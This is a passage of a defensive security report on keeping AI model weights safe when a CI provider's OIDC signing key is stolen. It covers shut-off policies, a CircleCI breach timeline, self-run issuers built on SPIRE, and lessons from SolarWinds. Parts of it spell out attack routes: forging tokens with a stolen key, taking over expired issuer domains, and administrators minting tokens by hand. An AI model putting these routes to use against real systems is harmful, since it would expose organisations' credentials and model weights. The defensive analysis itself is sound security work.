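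A thief whose session has enough permissions can get around both policies by creating a new user with a permanent access key, because requests made with that key carry neither `aws:FederatedProvider` nor `aws:TokenIssueTime`.

The company should write these policies in advance and test them on a few unimportant accounts. At least two people should be able to attach them at any hour, using a login that doesn't depend on the build service.

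### The cost of halted deployments

Shutting off the issuer stops every job that needs cloud access, so nobody will want to do it for a false alarm. Let *p* be the probability that the alarm is real, *L* the loss that a shut-off would still prevent, *H* the hourly cost of halted deployments and *T* the number of hours they stay halted. Shutting off the issuer is worthwhile if *pL* > *HT*.

The hypothetical developer with 120 roles might lose $20,000 an hour while nothing can deploy, and expect the halt to last 72 hours, for a total of $1.44 million. If a shut-off would prevent a $500 million loss, it is worthwhile when the chance of a real theft is above about 0.3%.

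If shutting off only the five exposed roles that read weights costs $1,000 an hour, the threshold falls to about 0.014%. Those five should therefore be shut off at the first credible warning. The other 112 can stay on until there is stronger evidence, except any that an attacker could use to reach the weights by deploying code or changing permissions.

An emergency deployment route, which lets engineers build and deploy without the build service, lowers *H*. It requires a copy of the source code outside GitHub, a store of the packages the build needs, and a machine on the company's network that staff reach through the company's own login. Two people should approve each deployment, since the usual automatic checks won't run. The company should practise with a real release, perhaps twice a year, because a script that nobody has used for 18 months will probably fail.

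An intruder who has stolen the issuer's signing key may also be reading the build service's secret store. Creating a permanent AWS key and storing it there would let deployments resume within minutes, but could give the intruder that key too.

### Searching the logs and restoring trust

Once urgent deployments can continue, investigators should search the logs from the earliest date the thief could have had the key. They need to:

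- match every login that used the issuer's tokens to a job;
- follow the access key from each unexplained login through its later actions, including any roles it assumed;
- look for new users, access keys, issuers and changes to trust policies;
- compare each package release with the build that should have produced it.

Responders should save copies of the logs at the start of an investigation. CloudTrail's built-in event history goes back only 90 days, and the build service may keep its records for less time.

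The company shouldn't accept the issuer again just because the provider announces that its service is safe. Reasonable evidence would be:

1. The provider gives the date when the intruder could first have used or copied the key, and explains how.
2. The old key has left the JWKS, and enough time has passed for relying parties to drop their cached copies.
3. The provider created the new key after removing the intruder, on systems the intruder never controlled.
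4. The provider gives the customer a record of the tokens it issued during the period, so that investigators can finish matching logins to jobs.
5. An outside investigator has confirmed the account.

The customer can check most of the second item itself. If the provider says nobody took the signing key, it should explain what would have prevented the theft. If an HSM protected the key, the provider should also say whether the intruder used the HSM to sign false tokens.

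Roles with no path to the weights can be re-enabled first. If the provider never finds out how the thief got in, as happened at Microsoft, the roles that can reach the weights should stay disabled.

### CircleCI's breach as a test of the plan

CircleCI's December 2022 breach shows how long a customer might wait for a warning. Malware on an engineer's laptop evaded the antivirus software and stole a login session that had already passed two-factor authentication. The engineer could create access tokens for production systems, so the intruder could too. According to CircleCI, the intruder took customers' stored secrets, tokens and keys. The data was encrypted, but the intruder also extracted encryption keys from a running process.

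CircleCI's report doesn't say that anyone took its token-signing key. The last column imagines that the intruder had taken it on 22 December.

| Date (UTC) | What happened | With a stolen signing key |
|---|---|---|
| 16 December | Malware infects the laptop | No effect yet |
| 19 December | The intruder explores CircleCI's systems | No effect yet |
| 22 December | The intruder takes the data | The thief can forge tokens for any customer |
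| 29 December | A customer reports suspicious activity on GitHub | The thief has had the key for a week |
| 31 December | CircleCI starts replacing customers' GitHub access tokens | Other customers still have no warning |
| 4 January | CircleCI finds the route and replaces its production machines | The key still works unless CircleCI also withdraws it |
| 5 January, 02:30 | CircleCI alerts customers (still 4 January in California) | Customers can start shutting off the issuer |
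| 13 January | CircleCI publishes its full report | Customers learn the full dates |

The thief would have had about 13 days before customers got a warning. At one gigabit per second, that is enough to copy about 140 terabytes. Even a customer with a perfect shut-off procedure would have started it far too late to protect its weights. Only the controls already in place would have helped: the block on build roles reading weights, the network conditions and the separate decryption permission.

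Regular key rotation might have shortened the exposure. The intruder's last recorded activity in CircleCI's systems was on 22 December, so this looks like a one-time theft of the key. If keys had rotated every 7 days, the stolen key would have expired by 29 December, plus the cache delay. With 30-day rotation, it would have had about a 43% chance of expiring within the 13 days.

Matching logins to jobs could have given an earlier warning. If the intruder had used a forged token on 23 December, a customer that compared its records every hour could have noticed that day. This is plausible because a customer also discovered the real breach. Customers could also search CloudTrail for eight IP addresses that the intruder had used, but CircleCI published them only with its full report.

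The breach also shows why customers should search their logs promptly. The first alert, *CircleCI security alert* (Zuber, 2023), told customers to check their logs from 21 December, but the full report moved the date back to 16 December. CircleCI let customers query 30 days of its own audit log, so anyone who waited until after 15 January would have started losing the first days of the period.

CircleCI told customers on 5 January that they could safely build. By then it had replaced its production machines and access keys, but it hadn't yet published how the intruder got in. Under the conditions above, a customer would have waited at least for the full report, which came almost nine days after the alert. At $20,000 an hour, halting completely for that long would cost about $4.2 million, which shows the value of an emergency route. The report doesn't mention the signing key, so the customer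 would still have had to ask CircleCI about it before restoring the most sensitive roles.

CircleCI recommended OIDC tokens after the breach, which was good advice for most customers. A customer that used only OIDC had no cloud keys in CircleCI's store for the intruder to take. Customers with stored keys had a lot of work to do. The UK Ministry of Justice's *Incident on 2023-01-05* (2023) describes replacing keys in five phases, because teams had shared accounts and nobody was sure which secrets the intruder had. The work lasted until 1 February, four weeks after the alert. One follow-up action was to replace AWS keys with OIDC-based roles for software on the ministry's Kubernetes platform.

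But the advice relies on the signing key being harder to steal than the secrets were. An intruder who can extract encryption keys from a running process could extract a signing key the same way if the issuer kept it in ordinary memory. The breach didn't affect customers who ran CircleCI's software on their own servers, which is one argument for running your own issuer.

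## Setting up an issuer of one's own

An organisation that runs its own issuer controls the signing key and the claims in the tokens. If the role that reads `example-lab`'s weights trusts only such an issuer, someone who steals GitHub's signing key can't forge a token that the role will accept. The company then has to protect its own signing key, give each job the right identity, and publish the public keys where the cloud can fetch them, all of which GitHub would otherwise do.

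### Who holds the key and who writes the claims

| Option | Who holds the signing key | Who writes the claims |
|---|---|---|
| Self-managed GitHub or GitLab server | The company, on that server | The vendor's software, from the company's own records |
| SPIRE | The company, in a key service, on disk or in memory | SPIRE, from entries that the company's administrators create |
| Kubernetes cluster the company runs | The company, on disk or in an external signer | The cluster's API server |
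| Kubernetes cluster a cloud provider runs | The cloud provider | The cluster's API server, which the provider also runs |
| Cloud identity of the build machine | The cloud provider | The cloud provider, from the role the company attached |

The last two aren't own issuers in the strict sense, but they do remove the dependence on a CI provider's key.

#### Self-managed GitHub and GitLab

A self-managed CI server requires the fewest changes from developers, because their workflow files stay almost the same. GitHub Enterprise Server issues tokens with `https://HOSTNAME/_services/token` as the issuer URL, and a self-managed GitLab server uses its own domain.

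AWS can test fewer claims from these servers. Its new conditions on numeric IDs work for GitHub's and GitLab's shared issuers, but GitLab says that AWS can test only the subject for a self-managed server. The few standard claims that Classmethod lists, such as the audience and email address, don't include a project ID either, so the company has to put the ID in the subject. GitHub's `@` format isn't available on Enterprise Server, but an administrator can build the subject from the fields `repository_id` and `context`, as in `repository_id:74:environment:prod`. GitLab can build a subject from the project ID and branch, and since version 18.7 can add whether the branch is protected.

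The signing key is harder to improve. GitLab publishes a short script that replaces the key in the server's database, and the server starts signing with the new key at once. According to the source code in Debian's copy of GitLab, the server publishes only one build key at a time and sets a 24-hour cache time for relying parties. The company can therefore plan an overlap between the old and new keys only if it hosts its own copy of the key set and adds the new public key there a day before the switch.

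CircleCI may have a similar limit. A customer, Jalingam, reports in *Direct KMS / HSM-Backed Signing Support* that CircleCI's signing code loads the private key into memory and cannot call an HSM.

A self-managed server also runs much the same code as the shared one, so it can have the same claim-generation bugs. The company has to install the fixes itself. GitHub ended support for Enterprise Server 3.17 in August 2026 and won't patch it, even for critical flaws.

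#### SPIRE

SPIFFE is an open standard for naming and identifying running software, and SPIRE is the main program that implements it. A central SPIRE server signs the tokens, and an agent on each machine passes them to the programs running there.

1. The agent proves to the server which machine it is on, for example with its Trusted Platform Module (TPM) chip.
2. A program asks the agent for a token. It presents no password.
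3. The agent asks the operating system about the program, such as which user runs it and the hash of its executable file.
4. If the answers match an entry that an administrator created, the server signs a token whose subject is the name in that entry, such as `spiffe://example-lab.example/weights/eval`.

SPIRE relies on the operating system to identify programs, so an intruder with full control of a machine can pose as any program registered on it. The intruder can't get identities that the server assigns only to other machines.

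Avirneni suggests that SPIRE can also identify jobs on GitHub's own machines. The first step is difficult because the company has no security chip or cloud account on those machines. The SPIRE agent would need either a stored secret, which OIDC was supposed to remove, or a GitHub token, which would make the company depend on GitHub's key again.

#### Kubernetes

Kubernetes, which runs programs in containers across many machines, gives each program a service account and signs tokens that name that account. A company that runs its builds on its own cluster can register the cluster's issuer in AWS. The token's subject has the form `system:serviceaccount:NAMESPACE:NAME`, so anyone allowed to start a program under that service account gets its identity.

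By default, the signing key is a file that the API server reads when it starts. Kubernetes' *KEP-740* (2019), the design for moving the key elsewhere, notes that anyone with privileged access to that file system could copy the key, and that replacing it requires a restart. Since version 1.36, Kubernetes has had stable support for an external signer, which can keep the key in an HSM. The API server still writes the claims and sends them to be signed, so an intruder who controls it can obtain false tokens without seeing the key. If the signer fails, the cluster can't issue new tokens, and an API server that restarts during the outage won't come back up.

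#### The build machine's cloud identity

If the build machine and the weights are both in AWS, the company doesn't need an issuer. Latacora's *OIDC workload identity on AWS* (2025) explains that every virtual machine can have a role, and that a local address called the metadata service supplies temporary credentials for it. The company already trusts AWS to store the weights, so this adds no new party to trust.

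The role belongs to the whole machine, so a malicious package in any job there can usually request the same credentials. The machine should therefore run only jobs that are allowed to read the weights.

The identity can also be used in a different cloud. In a lab exercise by Puma Security, an AWS role accepts the identity of an Azure virtual machine if the audience and the machine's ID match. The role then depends on Microsoft's signing keys, the kind of key that Storm-0558 stole.

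#### Who chooses the job

Many companies connect their own machines to GitHub as runners, but GitHub still assigns the jobs those machines run. If any job on such a machine can obtain the identity with access to the weights, an intruder who controls GitHub can send a job there and read the weights without forging a token. The company's own issuer stops a thief who has only GitHub's signing key, because the key doesn't let the thief schedule jobs. Stopping an intruder who controls GitHub requires giving the identity to a fixed, reviewed program and letting GitHub's jobs only request results from it.

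### Brokers that exchange one token for another

A broker accepts a token from one issuer and signs a new token. A company can put a broker between GitHub and its cloud accounts, so that AWS trusts only the broker. Segat notes that this gives the company full control over whom it trusts, and that it can add an issuer without changing anything downstream. The company must then run the exchange service and maintain its rules.

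A broker that checks only GitHub's token still depends on GitHub's key. Someone who steals that key can forge a token, which the broker will accept as valid and exchange for a genuine token of its own. The exchange can also mislead investigators, because the AWS logs will show the company's own issuer. The broker would be better protected if it also required evidence that can't be forged with GitHub's key.

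| What the broker demands | Thief with only GitHub's key | Intruder who controls GitHub |
|---|---|---|
| A GitHub token | Gets in | Gets in |
| A token, and GitHub's answer that this job is running and hasn't logged in yet | Gets in only by copying a running job's ID before the job uses it | Gets in |
| A token, and proof from the cloud that the request comes from the company's own machine | Fails without a foothold on such a machine | Gets in if the machine takes jobs from GitHub |
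| A token, and an engineer's approval with a hardware security key | Needs the approval | Needs the approval |

AWS can supply such proof. SPIRL's *AWS Web Identity Token*, part of the documentation for a commercial SPIFFE issuer, describes an agent that uses its AWS role to get a short-lived token signed by AWS. The issuer checks this token before granting the agent an identity. A company's own issuer must also check that the account number in the token is the company's, because other AWS customers can get tokens too.

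Microsoft's *Amazon Web Services Federation* describes an older form of proof, the instance identity document, which is a signed file that gives a virtual machine's account, region and ID. Any program that has run on the machine could have copied the file, so it is weaker evidence that a given request came from that machine.

### OpenPubkey and several signers

BastionZero's OpenPubkey protocol adds the holder's key to an ordinary OIDC token. According to *OIDC^2* (2023), a paper on a similar design, the software that requests the token creates a key pair and sends a hash of the public key as a "nonce", a value that the issuer copies into the token before signing it. The software then signs with its private key. GitHub's build tokens have no nonce, so a job would put the hash in the audience instead.

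This keeps a thief from using a stolen token without the matching private key. It doesn't by itself protect against theft of the issuer's signing key, because someone with that key can forge a token containing the hash of their own public key. To address this, OpenPubkey supports an optional cosigner, which authenticates the user separately, for instance with a hardware security key, and adds a second signature. A relying party that requires both signatures is safe unless an attacker compromises both the issuer and the cosigner.

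A build job can't touch a security key, so its cosigner would need the same independent evidence as a broker. The relying party would also need to have the cosigner's public key, check the signatures and recompute the hash. AWS does none of this, and it would reject the token anyway because the audience would differ for every key pair. The company would have to run its own verifier and have it obtain the AWS credentials.

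*OIDC^2* also objects that whoever requests the token chooses the key, so users have to know which login services to trust. For the same reason, malicious code in a build job with `id-token: write` could bind its own key to the job's identity.

Another approach is to require tokens from two unrelated issuers. If each issuer has a 1% chance of key theft in a year and the thefts are independent, the chance that both happen is 0.01%. Accepting a token from either issuer instead raises the risk to about 2%. The relying party must check both tokens and confirm that they describe the same job. AWS accepts only one token per exchange, so this approach also needs a verifier in front of AWS.

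Threshold signing avoids changing the relying party. Several servers each hold a share of one key, and a minimum number of them must cooperate to sign. With the RSA method described earlier, two servers can hold exponents *d*₁ and *d*₂ that add up to *d*. Each raises *m* to its own exponent, and multiplying the results gives the usual signature:

*m*^*d*₁ · *m*^*d*₂ mod *n* = *m*^*d* mod *n*

AWS would accept this signature just as it would accept one made by a single server. PASTA, a 2018 design by Agrawal, Miao and colleagues, applies the idea to password logins, with each server checking the user before it contributes. For builds, each server would have to check the job independently. If the second server signs whatever the first one sends, an intruder needs to control only the first.

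### A role that reads weights, step by step

Suppose `example-lab` tests its models on its own GPU servers, outside AWS, but keeps the weights in an AWS bucket. The servers have no AWS role to use, so the company sets up SPIRE. It runs the SPIRE server in a separate AWS account that build jobs can't reach.

**1. Creating the key in an HSM.** SPIRE can keep its signing keys in AWS KMS, whose hardware meets the strictest storage rule in NIST's draft. The most important settings for this are below, based on SPIFFE's *SPIRE Server Configuration Reference*. A working server also needs a database and a data directory.

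```hcl
server {
  trust_domain         = "example-lab.example"
  jwt_issuer           = "https://issuer.example-lab.example"
  jwt_key_type         = "rsa-2048"
  ca_ttl               = "168h"
  default_jwt_svid_ttl = "5m"
  audit_log_enabled    = true
}
plugins {
  KeyManager "aws_kms" {
    plugin_data {
      region              = "us-west-2"
      key_identifier_file = "/opt/spire/key-id"
      key_policy_file     = "/opt/spire/key-policy.json"
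    }
  }
  NodeAttestor "tpm_devid" {
    plugin_data {
      devid_ca_path       = "/opt/spire/machine-ca.pem"
      endorsement_ca_path = "/opt/spire/tpm-makers.pem"
    }
  }
}
```

SPIRE creates the keys inside KMS. The policy file should let only the SPIRE server's role sign with them. `jwt_issuer` must be an `https://` URL. The sample token in Avirneni's paper has `spiffe://org.example` as its issuer, which AWS wouldn't accept.

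**2. Design the claims.** AWS will test the subject, so the company needs one name for one purpose and should never give that name to a different program. The earlier questions for judging an issuer's claims apply here too. This entry assigns the name to a single program on a single machine:

```bash
spire-server entry create \
  -parentID spiffe://example-lab.example/spire/agent/tpm_devid/MACHINE \
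  -spiffeID spiffe://example-lab.example/weights/eval \
  -selector unix:user:weights-eval \
  -selector unix:sha256:PROGRAM_HASH
```

The program must meet both selectors. The hash check needs the agent's `discover_workload_path` setting, and it helps only if the program is a compiled file, because the hash of a Python interpreter would match any Python script. GitHub's jobs run as a different user, so they can request a test but can't obtain the token.

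**3. Publish the key set.** SPIRE includes a small web service that publishes the discovery document and, at `/keys`, the JWKS. It checks for new keys every 10 seconds by default. For Google Cloud or Vault, the company could upload the keys instead, but AWS has to fetch them.

**4. Register the issuer in AWS.** The administrator creates a record in the account that holds the role, with an audience used for nothing else:

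```bash
aws iam create-open-id-connect-provider \
  --url https://issuer.example-lab.example \
  --client-id-list example-lab-weights
```

The role's trust policy then names only this issuer:

```json
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [{
    "Effect": "Allow",
    "Action": "sts:AssumeRoleWithWebIdentity",
    "Principal": {
      "Federated": "arn:aws:iam::111122223333:oidc-provider/issuer.example-lab.example"
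    },
    "Condition": {
      "StringEquals": {
        "issuer.example-lab.example:sub": "spiffe://example-lab.example/weights/eval",
        "issuer.example-lab.example:aud": "example-lab-weights",
        "aws:SourceVpcArn": "arn:aws:ec2:us-west-2:111122223333:vpc/vpc-111bbb22"
      }
    }
  }]
}
```

The GPU servers reach AWS through a private link to that VPC, so they meet the network condition. If the company limits which issuers its AWS organisation accepts, it must add the new issuer to the list. It must also remove any statement that trusts GitHub's issuer from the role's trust policy, or GitHub tokens can still be used to assume the role.

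The same issuer can serve other relying parties. OpenAI, for example, accepts SPIFFE tokens for its API and asks for a dedicated audience. Separate audiences stop a service that receives a token from using it elsewhere.

**5. Schedule rotation.** SPIRE replaces its keys automatically. According to its source code, the server publishes the next key when half of the current key's life remains and switches to it when a sixth remains, so relying parties get notice equal to a third of `ca_ttl`. The default of 24 hours gives 8 hours' notice, which is less than the 24-hour cache time assumed earlier for AWS. The 168 hours set above gives 56 hours' notice. The company should confirm this timing with the script for recording key sets and run at least ten rotations on a test server, because HashiCorp's fault appeared after the ninth.

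**6. Log every signature.** SPIRE's audit log is off by default, which is why the configuration turns it on. KMS provides a second record, because each signature appears in CloudTrail as a `Sign` event:

```bash
jq -r '.Records[]
  | select(.eventSource == "kms.amazonaws.com" and .eventName == "Sign")
  | [.eventTime, .userIdentity.arn, .requestParameters.keyId] | @tsv' cloudtrail.json
```

If CloudTrail shows 41 signatures made with the token key and SPIRE's log accounts for only 40, someone may have used the key outside SPIRE. Customers of a shared issuer can't make this comparison. The logs should go to an account that the issuer's administrators can't change.

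**7. Changes to key access should require two people.** SPIRE creates and rotates keys automatically, so the rule should cover everything that controls who can use them: the KMS policy, the server's software and role, the registration entries, and the domain's DNS records. One engineer proposes a change and a second approves it. Like the script that updates pinned keys, the system that applies the change shouldn't log in with GitHub's tokens.

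**8. Test recovery.** SPIRE has commands for replacing a key by hand:

```bash
spire-server localauthority jwt prepare
spire-server localauthority jwt activate -authorityID NEW
spire-server localauthority jwt taint -authorityID OLD
spire-server localauthority jwt revoke -authorityID OLD
```

The last command removes the old key from the published set, but AWS may keep its cached copy for a while. Deleting the issuer's record in AWS and registering a new address revokes the key faster, and here it affects only one role. Live sessions have to be ended separately.

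In a second exercise, the company should destroy the test server and rebuild it. Losing the private key does little harm, because SPIRE can create another and AWS will fetch the new public key. The registration entries and control of the domain are harder to replace, so the company should back up the entries and protect the domain.

### Faults that an own issuer introduces

#### A domain that someone else registers

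AWS trusts whoever controls the issuer's web address. If `example-lab` changes its name and lets `example-lab.example` expire, a stranger can register the domain, get a valid TLS certificate and publish their own key set. The stranger can then sign a token with the expected subject without stealing a key. Any role that still trusts the address will accept the token unless a network condition blocks it.

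Gautam Peri of Microsoft demonstrated this attack at the DEF CON security conference in 2025. Conference Intel's *Uncovering Hidden Threats* summarises his talk about "dangling issuers", which are deleted or unregistered domains that Microsoft Entra credentials still trusted. In two live demonstrations, Peri used such issuers to take secrets from Azure Key Vault.

A storage bucket can cause the same problem. For a server that the internet can't reach, GitLab's *Configure OpenID Connect in AWS to retrieve temporary credentials* describes copying the discovery document and public keys to an S3 bucket and using the bucket's address as the issuer. GitLab warns that an unsecured bucket could let someone take over every linked cloud account. Deleting the bucket may also let someone else take its name.

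This command finds issuers in an AWS account that no longer respond:

```bash
aws iam list-open-id-connect-providers \
  --query 'OpenIDConnectProviderList[].Arn' --output text |
tr '\t' '\n' | sed 's|.*oidc-provider/||' |
while read -r issuer; do
  curl -fsS --max-time 5 -o /dev/null \
    "https://$issuer/.well-known/openid-configuration" || echo "CHECK $issuer"
done
```

A domain that a stranger has taken will respond normally, so the company should also check who owns the domain and compare the keys of each issuer it runs with its records. When it retires an issuer, it should remove it from the trusted providers in every cloud account before giving up the domain or bucket. It should renew the domain for several years at a time, under an account that doesn't belong to one employee.

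#### A key set that must stay available

If AWS can't fetch the keys, new logins fail, and the company can't read its weights until the address works again. GitLab lists several causes of this failure, including a firewall and responses that take more than five seconds.

According to klinux's *OIDC id_tokens (keyless cloud auth)*, AWS, Google and Microsoft publish no fixed address range for these downloads, so the company can't solve this by limiting its firewall to the cloud's addresses. The document recommends publicly exposing only the paths that serve the discovery document and public keys.

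Static copies on a reliable web host are less likely to fail than the signing server. The payments company Square copies its SPIRE keys to a public address, according to its *AWS OIDC Authentication with SPIFFE*. But if the copying stops unnoticed, everything works until SPIRE starts signing with a key that isn't in the copy. An hourly check should compare the copy with the keys SPIRE publishes and alert someone to any difference well within this configuration's 56-hour notice period.

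AWS's IAM Roles Anywhere service needs no public key set because it accepts certificates instead of tokens, and SPIRE can issue those too. Teleport's *Configuring Workload Identity and AWS OIDC Federation* says people generally consider certificates more secure. The program proves that it holds a private key, so an eavesdropper gets nothing reusable. The company gives AWS the signing authority's certificate directly, so someone who registers an expired domain can't substitute their own keys. The authority's private key still needs the same protection as a token issuer's signing key.

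#### Administrators who can write any claim

A SPIRE administrator can obtain the weights identity with one command:

```bash
spire-server jwt mint \
  -spiffeID spiffe://example-lab.example/weights/eval \
  -audience example-lab-weights
```

The command bypasses the checks on the machine and program, and KMS signs the result because the request comes from the real server. A GitLab administrator who can replace the signing key, or a Kubernetes administrator who can start programs under any service account, has much the same power. When an organization runs its own issuer, the person with this power is a colleague who knows which role matters, or an intruder using that colleague's laptop. At GitHub, it would be an employee of another company who had little idea which role mattered.

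The company can reduce this risk by allowing no routine logins to the SPIRE server and requiring two people for an emergency login. An alert should fire whenever someone mints a token by hand. The network condition on the role still helps because an administrator's token won't work from a laptop at home. Someone who controls the issuer and also has a foothold on the company's network can still read the weights, so the people who run the issuer shouldn't be the ones who run the GPU servers.

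## Whether an AI developer should run its own issuer

Most AI developers should first remove their build jobs' access to model weights, because that protects the weights no matter who holds the signing key. A developer's own issuer makes sense for the few jobs that need the weights, but only if the developer can keep intruders out of the server that signs the tokens. In the 2020 SolarWinds campaign, attackers stole signing keys from organisations that ran their own login issuers.

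### What a company gains

Someone who steals the signing key for GitHub's OIDC issuer can use it against any customer whose roles trust that issuer, including customers they hadn't planned to attack. An AI developer is safe from such opportunistic attacks on its model weights if the roles that can read them trust only its own issuer. Running its own issuer helps less against a thief who wanted that developer's weights from the start, since they can attack the developer's issuer instead.

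An AI developer that runs its own issuer can also react faster. If the issuer serves only one role, the developer can replace the signing key as soon as a login looks suspicious, because doing so would interrupt a few test runs rather than releases at thousands of organisations. The developer also controls the names in the tokens, so no stranger can register an abandoned name.

The best argument for an AI developer running its own issuer is probably visibility. Galluzzo and Regenscheid warn that US agencies can't always see enough of the services they buy to notice and deal with attacks. GitHub's customers have the same problem, because only GitHub could tell them which tokens it signed. A company with its own issuer can check every cloud login against its own record of the tokens it signed.

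### What it takes on

GitHub may protect its signing key better than a customer could, but customers can't check this. A start-up that puts its own key in AWS KMS gets a hardware security module (HSM), and GitHub, GitLab and CircleCI don't document using one. It is harder to find people to patch the signing server, read its logs and notice unusual activity on a colleague's laptop, and a large provider has more people who can do this.

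*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), which draws on interviews with more than 30 experts, advises companies with basic security to rely on existing products, because home-made ones are more likely to add weaknesses than remove them. SPIRE is an existing product, so the advice applies mainly to writing an issuer from scratch. But a company that runs SPIRE still has to write its own registration entries and trust policies, and outsiders are unlikely to test them. Outside researchers found bugs at GitHub, GitLab and CircleCI partly because anyone can open an account there.

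Because the issuer's administrators can sign any token, the company should count each of them as a person with access to the weights. Some of RAND's experts wanted to limit such access to the low tens of people, while others thought such a large reduction was unnecessary or unworkable.

The developer also has to keep its issuer running. If GitHub still starts the jobs, a job that needs the issuer fails when either service is down. If each service is down 0.1% of the time and their outages never overlap, downtime for these jobs rises from about 9 hours a year to about 17.5.

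### The SolarWinds campaign

In 2020 intruders used malicious code in SolarWinds' Orion software to enter the networks of organisations that had installed it. The US government attributes the campaign to Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR, according to *Detecting Post-Compromise Threat Activity in Microsoft Cloud Environments*, an alert from CISA, the US cyber defence agency.

Some victims ran their own issuer for staff logins. Microsoft's Active Directory Federation Services (AD FS), which a company installs on its own servers, is widely used for this. AD FS signs SAML tokens with the private key of a "token-signing certificate", which is not a TLS certificate.

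CISA and Microsoft describe an attack that went roughly as follows:

1. The intruders got into the network through Orion. CISA was also investigating cases in which they might have guessed passwords or used poorly protected administrator credentials.
2. They gained administrator rights and used Windows' built-in tools to find the AD FS signing certificate.
3. With the certificate's private key, they signed tokens in the names of existing users, including highly privileged ones.
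4. Cloud services accepted the tokens without asking AD FS whether it had issued them.
5. Once in the cloud, the intruders added their own credentials to existing applications, so they no longer needed forged tokens.

Microsoft told customers to look for logins in which the only evidence of two-factor authentication was a token claim, which anyone with the signing key could write.

Attackers also had ways in besides Orion. The US National Security Agency's advisory *Detecting Abuse of Authentication Mechanisms* (2020) describes attackers who used a previously unknown flaw in VMware's login servers to forge tokens. It warns that cloud logins of this kind are only as trustworthy as the company's own systems for checking users, assigning permissions and signing tokens.

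An AI developer that runs its own issuer would own the signing key, but that wouldn't remove every shared point of failure. The organisations that ran Orion had separate signing keys but shared that software. The developer's issuer would also depend on outside software, such as SPIRE, the operating system and any monitoring program installed on the server.

The second lesson is that administrators need a login to the issuer's account that is separate from the company's ordinary staff login and protected by hardware security keys. AD FS relies on the company's main directory of users and computers, so an intruder who takes over the directory can usually take over AD FS too. A SPIRE server in a separate AWS account is better isolated, but if its administrators reach that account through the ordinary staff login, an intruder who can forge staff logins can become an administrator of the build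 issuer.

Recovery was also difficult. If a victim's signing key had been stolen, the safest option Microsoft offered was to stop trusting the victim's own issuer and move logins to Microsoft's cloud during the clean-up. Microsoft sells that cloud service, but the advice was sound because a new key isn't safe on a server that an intruder still controls. Three years later, Storm-0558 used a key stolen from Microsoft to read customers' email. The two cases show that skilled attackers can steal signing keys from organizations that run their own issuers and from providers, but they don't show which theft is more likely.

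Victims that kept AD FS had to replace the certificate carefully, because after a single ordinary rotation the old one keeps working for a grace period and the thief can go on using it. Microsoft's emergency procedure replaces the certificate immediately, creates a second new one and sends both to the cloud, which then drops the stolen one. Microsoft warns that this can interrupt service until every partner has the new certificates.

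### What an HSM would have changed

By default, AD FS keeps its signing keys on its own servers, according to Microsoft's *Best practices for securing Active Directory Federation Services*. Microsoft recommends an HSM but doesn't require one.

| What an intruder with administrator rights could do | Key on the server | Key in an HSM |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the key and forge tokens elsewhere | Yes | No |
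| Have the server sign false tokens | Yes | Yes, until the company removes the intruder |
| Add a second issuer that the cloud trusts | Yes | Yes |
| Keep using credentials already added to cloud applications | Yes | Yes |

With an HSM, each false signature could also have left a record, but the intruders could have avoided the HSM. CISA notes that an intruder with administrator access to AD FS can add a new trusted AD FS server instead of taking the key. On AWS, an intruder could similarly add another issuer to a role's trust policy or replace the company's published key set. An organisation-wide list of accepted issuers would block an added issuer in member accounts, but not a replaced key set.

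CISA recommends looking for cloud logins with no matching entries in the AD FS and directory logs. This is like matching AWS logins to GitHub jobs, but for a company that runs its own issuer. The check can reveal tokens forged outside the company's server, but may miss false tokens that the server itself issued. It also depends on having the logs. CISA warns that Microsoft's cloud services were unlikely to have kept records for more than 90 days, and that buying a licence with longer retention doesn't bring back old ones. A company that wants the visibility of running its own issuer should store its logs elsewhere from the first day.

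### What still depends on GitHub

Suppose `example-lab` gives its weights identity only to a testing program with a particular hash, but keeps the program's source code on GitHub. The hash protects the version already installed. When the company needs a new version, the following could happen:

1. An intruder who controls GitHub changes the source code.
2. A GitHub job builds the program.
3. A script registers the new program's hash with SPIRE.
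4. The malicious program asks for a token, and SPIRE issues one.

Every claim in the token is correct, and nobody has stolen a key. The company has moved its issuer but still lets GitHub decide which program gets the weights.

To remove that dependence, a reviewer can download the proposed commit (a saved version of the code), read it on their own computer and sign it with a key that GitHub doesn't hold. Reading it on GitHub's website isn't enough, because an intruder there could display harmless code in place of the real change. A build machine that takes no jobs from GitHub then checks the signature:

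```bash
git -c gpg.ssh.allowedSignersFile=/etc/release/reviewers \
  verify-commit "$APPROVED_COMMIT"
```

The file lists the reviewers' public keys. The build machine shouldn't also trust the key GitHub uses to sign changes made through its website. The value of `APPROVED_COMMIT` should come from the company's own approval record, because otherwise an intruder could supply an old signed version with a known flaw. The build machine should install packages only if their hashes match a reviewed list.

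Running its own issuer has some value for a company even without these steps, because it stops a thief who has only GitHub's signing key. An intruder who controls GitHub can still get in, but has to change a program or a job to do so, and the company's own machines may keep evidence of the change.

### Which attackers to plan for

RAND sorts attackers into five tiers of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5. Each tier has a matching security level, SL1 to SL5, which describes the protection a company needs to stop its attackers.

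| Tier | Attackers | Measures at the matching level that bear on an issuer |
|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Use standard security products |
| OC2 | Professional hackers making moderate or untargeted efforts | Have qualified security staff available at all times |
| OC3 | Major criminal groups, industrial spies and insiders | Require several people to approve sensitive actions; have two independent layers of security |
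| OC4 | Leading state-sponsored groups in their standard operations | Limit in hardware how fast data can leave; have four independent layers |
| OC5 | The most capable states in their few top-priority operations | Keep weights on an isolated network, except in production; have eight independent layers |

State-linked groups carried out both the SolarWinds and Storm-0558 intrusions, so OC4 is a reasonable tier to assume for the theft of a signing key. It isn't safe to treat OC4 as the minimum, though, because an OC3 group may have been capable of the CircleCI breach, which began with malware on one laptop.

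RAND's SL2 doesn't cover insider threats, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a company at that level. A start-up at SL2 that sets up its own issuer gives a few employees the power to sign tokens that can be used to read model weights, before it has defences against them misusing it.

If an AI developer replaces GitHub's issuer with its own, a single valid token is still enough to assume a cloud role, so the change doesn't add a layer of security. The developer could add one by also requiring an engineer's approval or a connection from the company's network, provided that the issuer's administrators can't bypass that requirement.

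Limits on outbound bandwidth work regardless of who signed the token. Copying a terabyte of weights takes about 93 days at one megabit per second, and a little over two hours at one gigabit. RAND's experts disagreed about these limits. Some considered them very effective and compatible with normal use, while others thought they would fail and badly hamper legitimate work.

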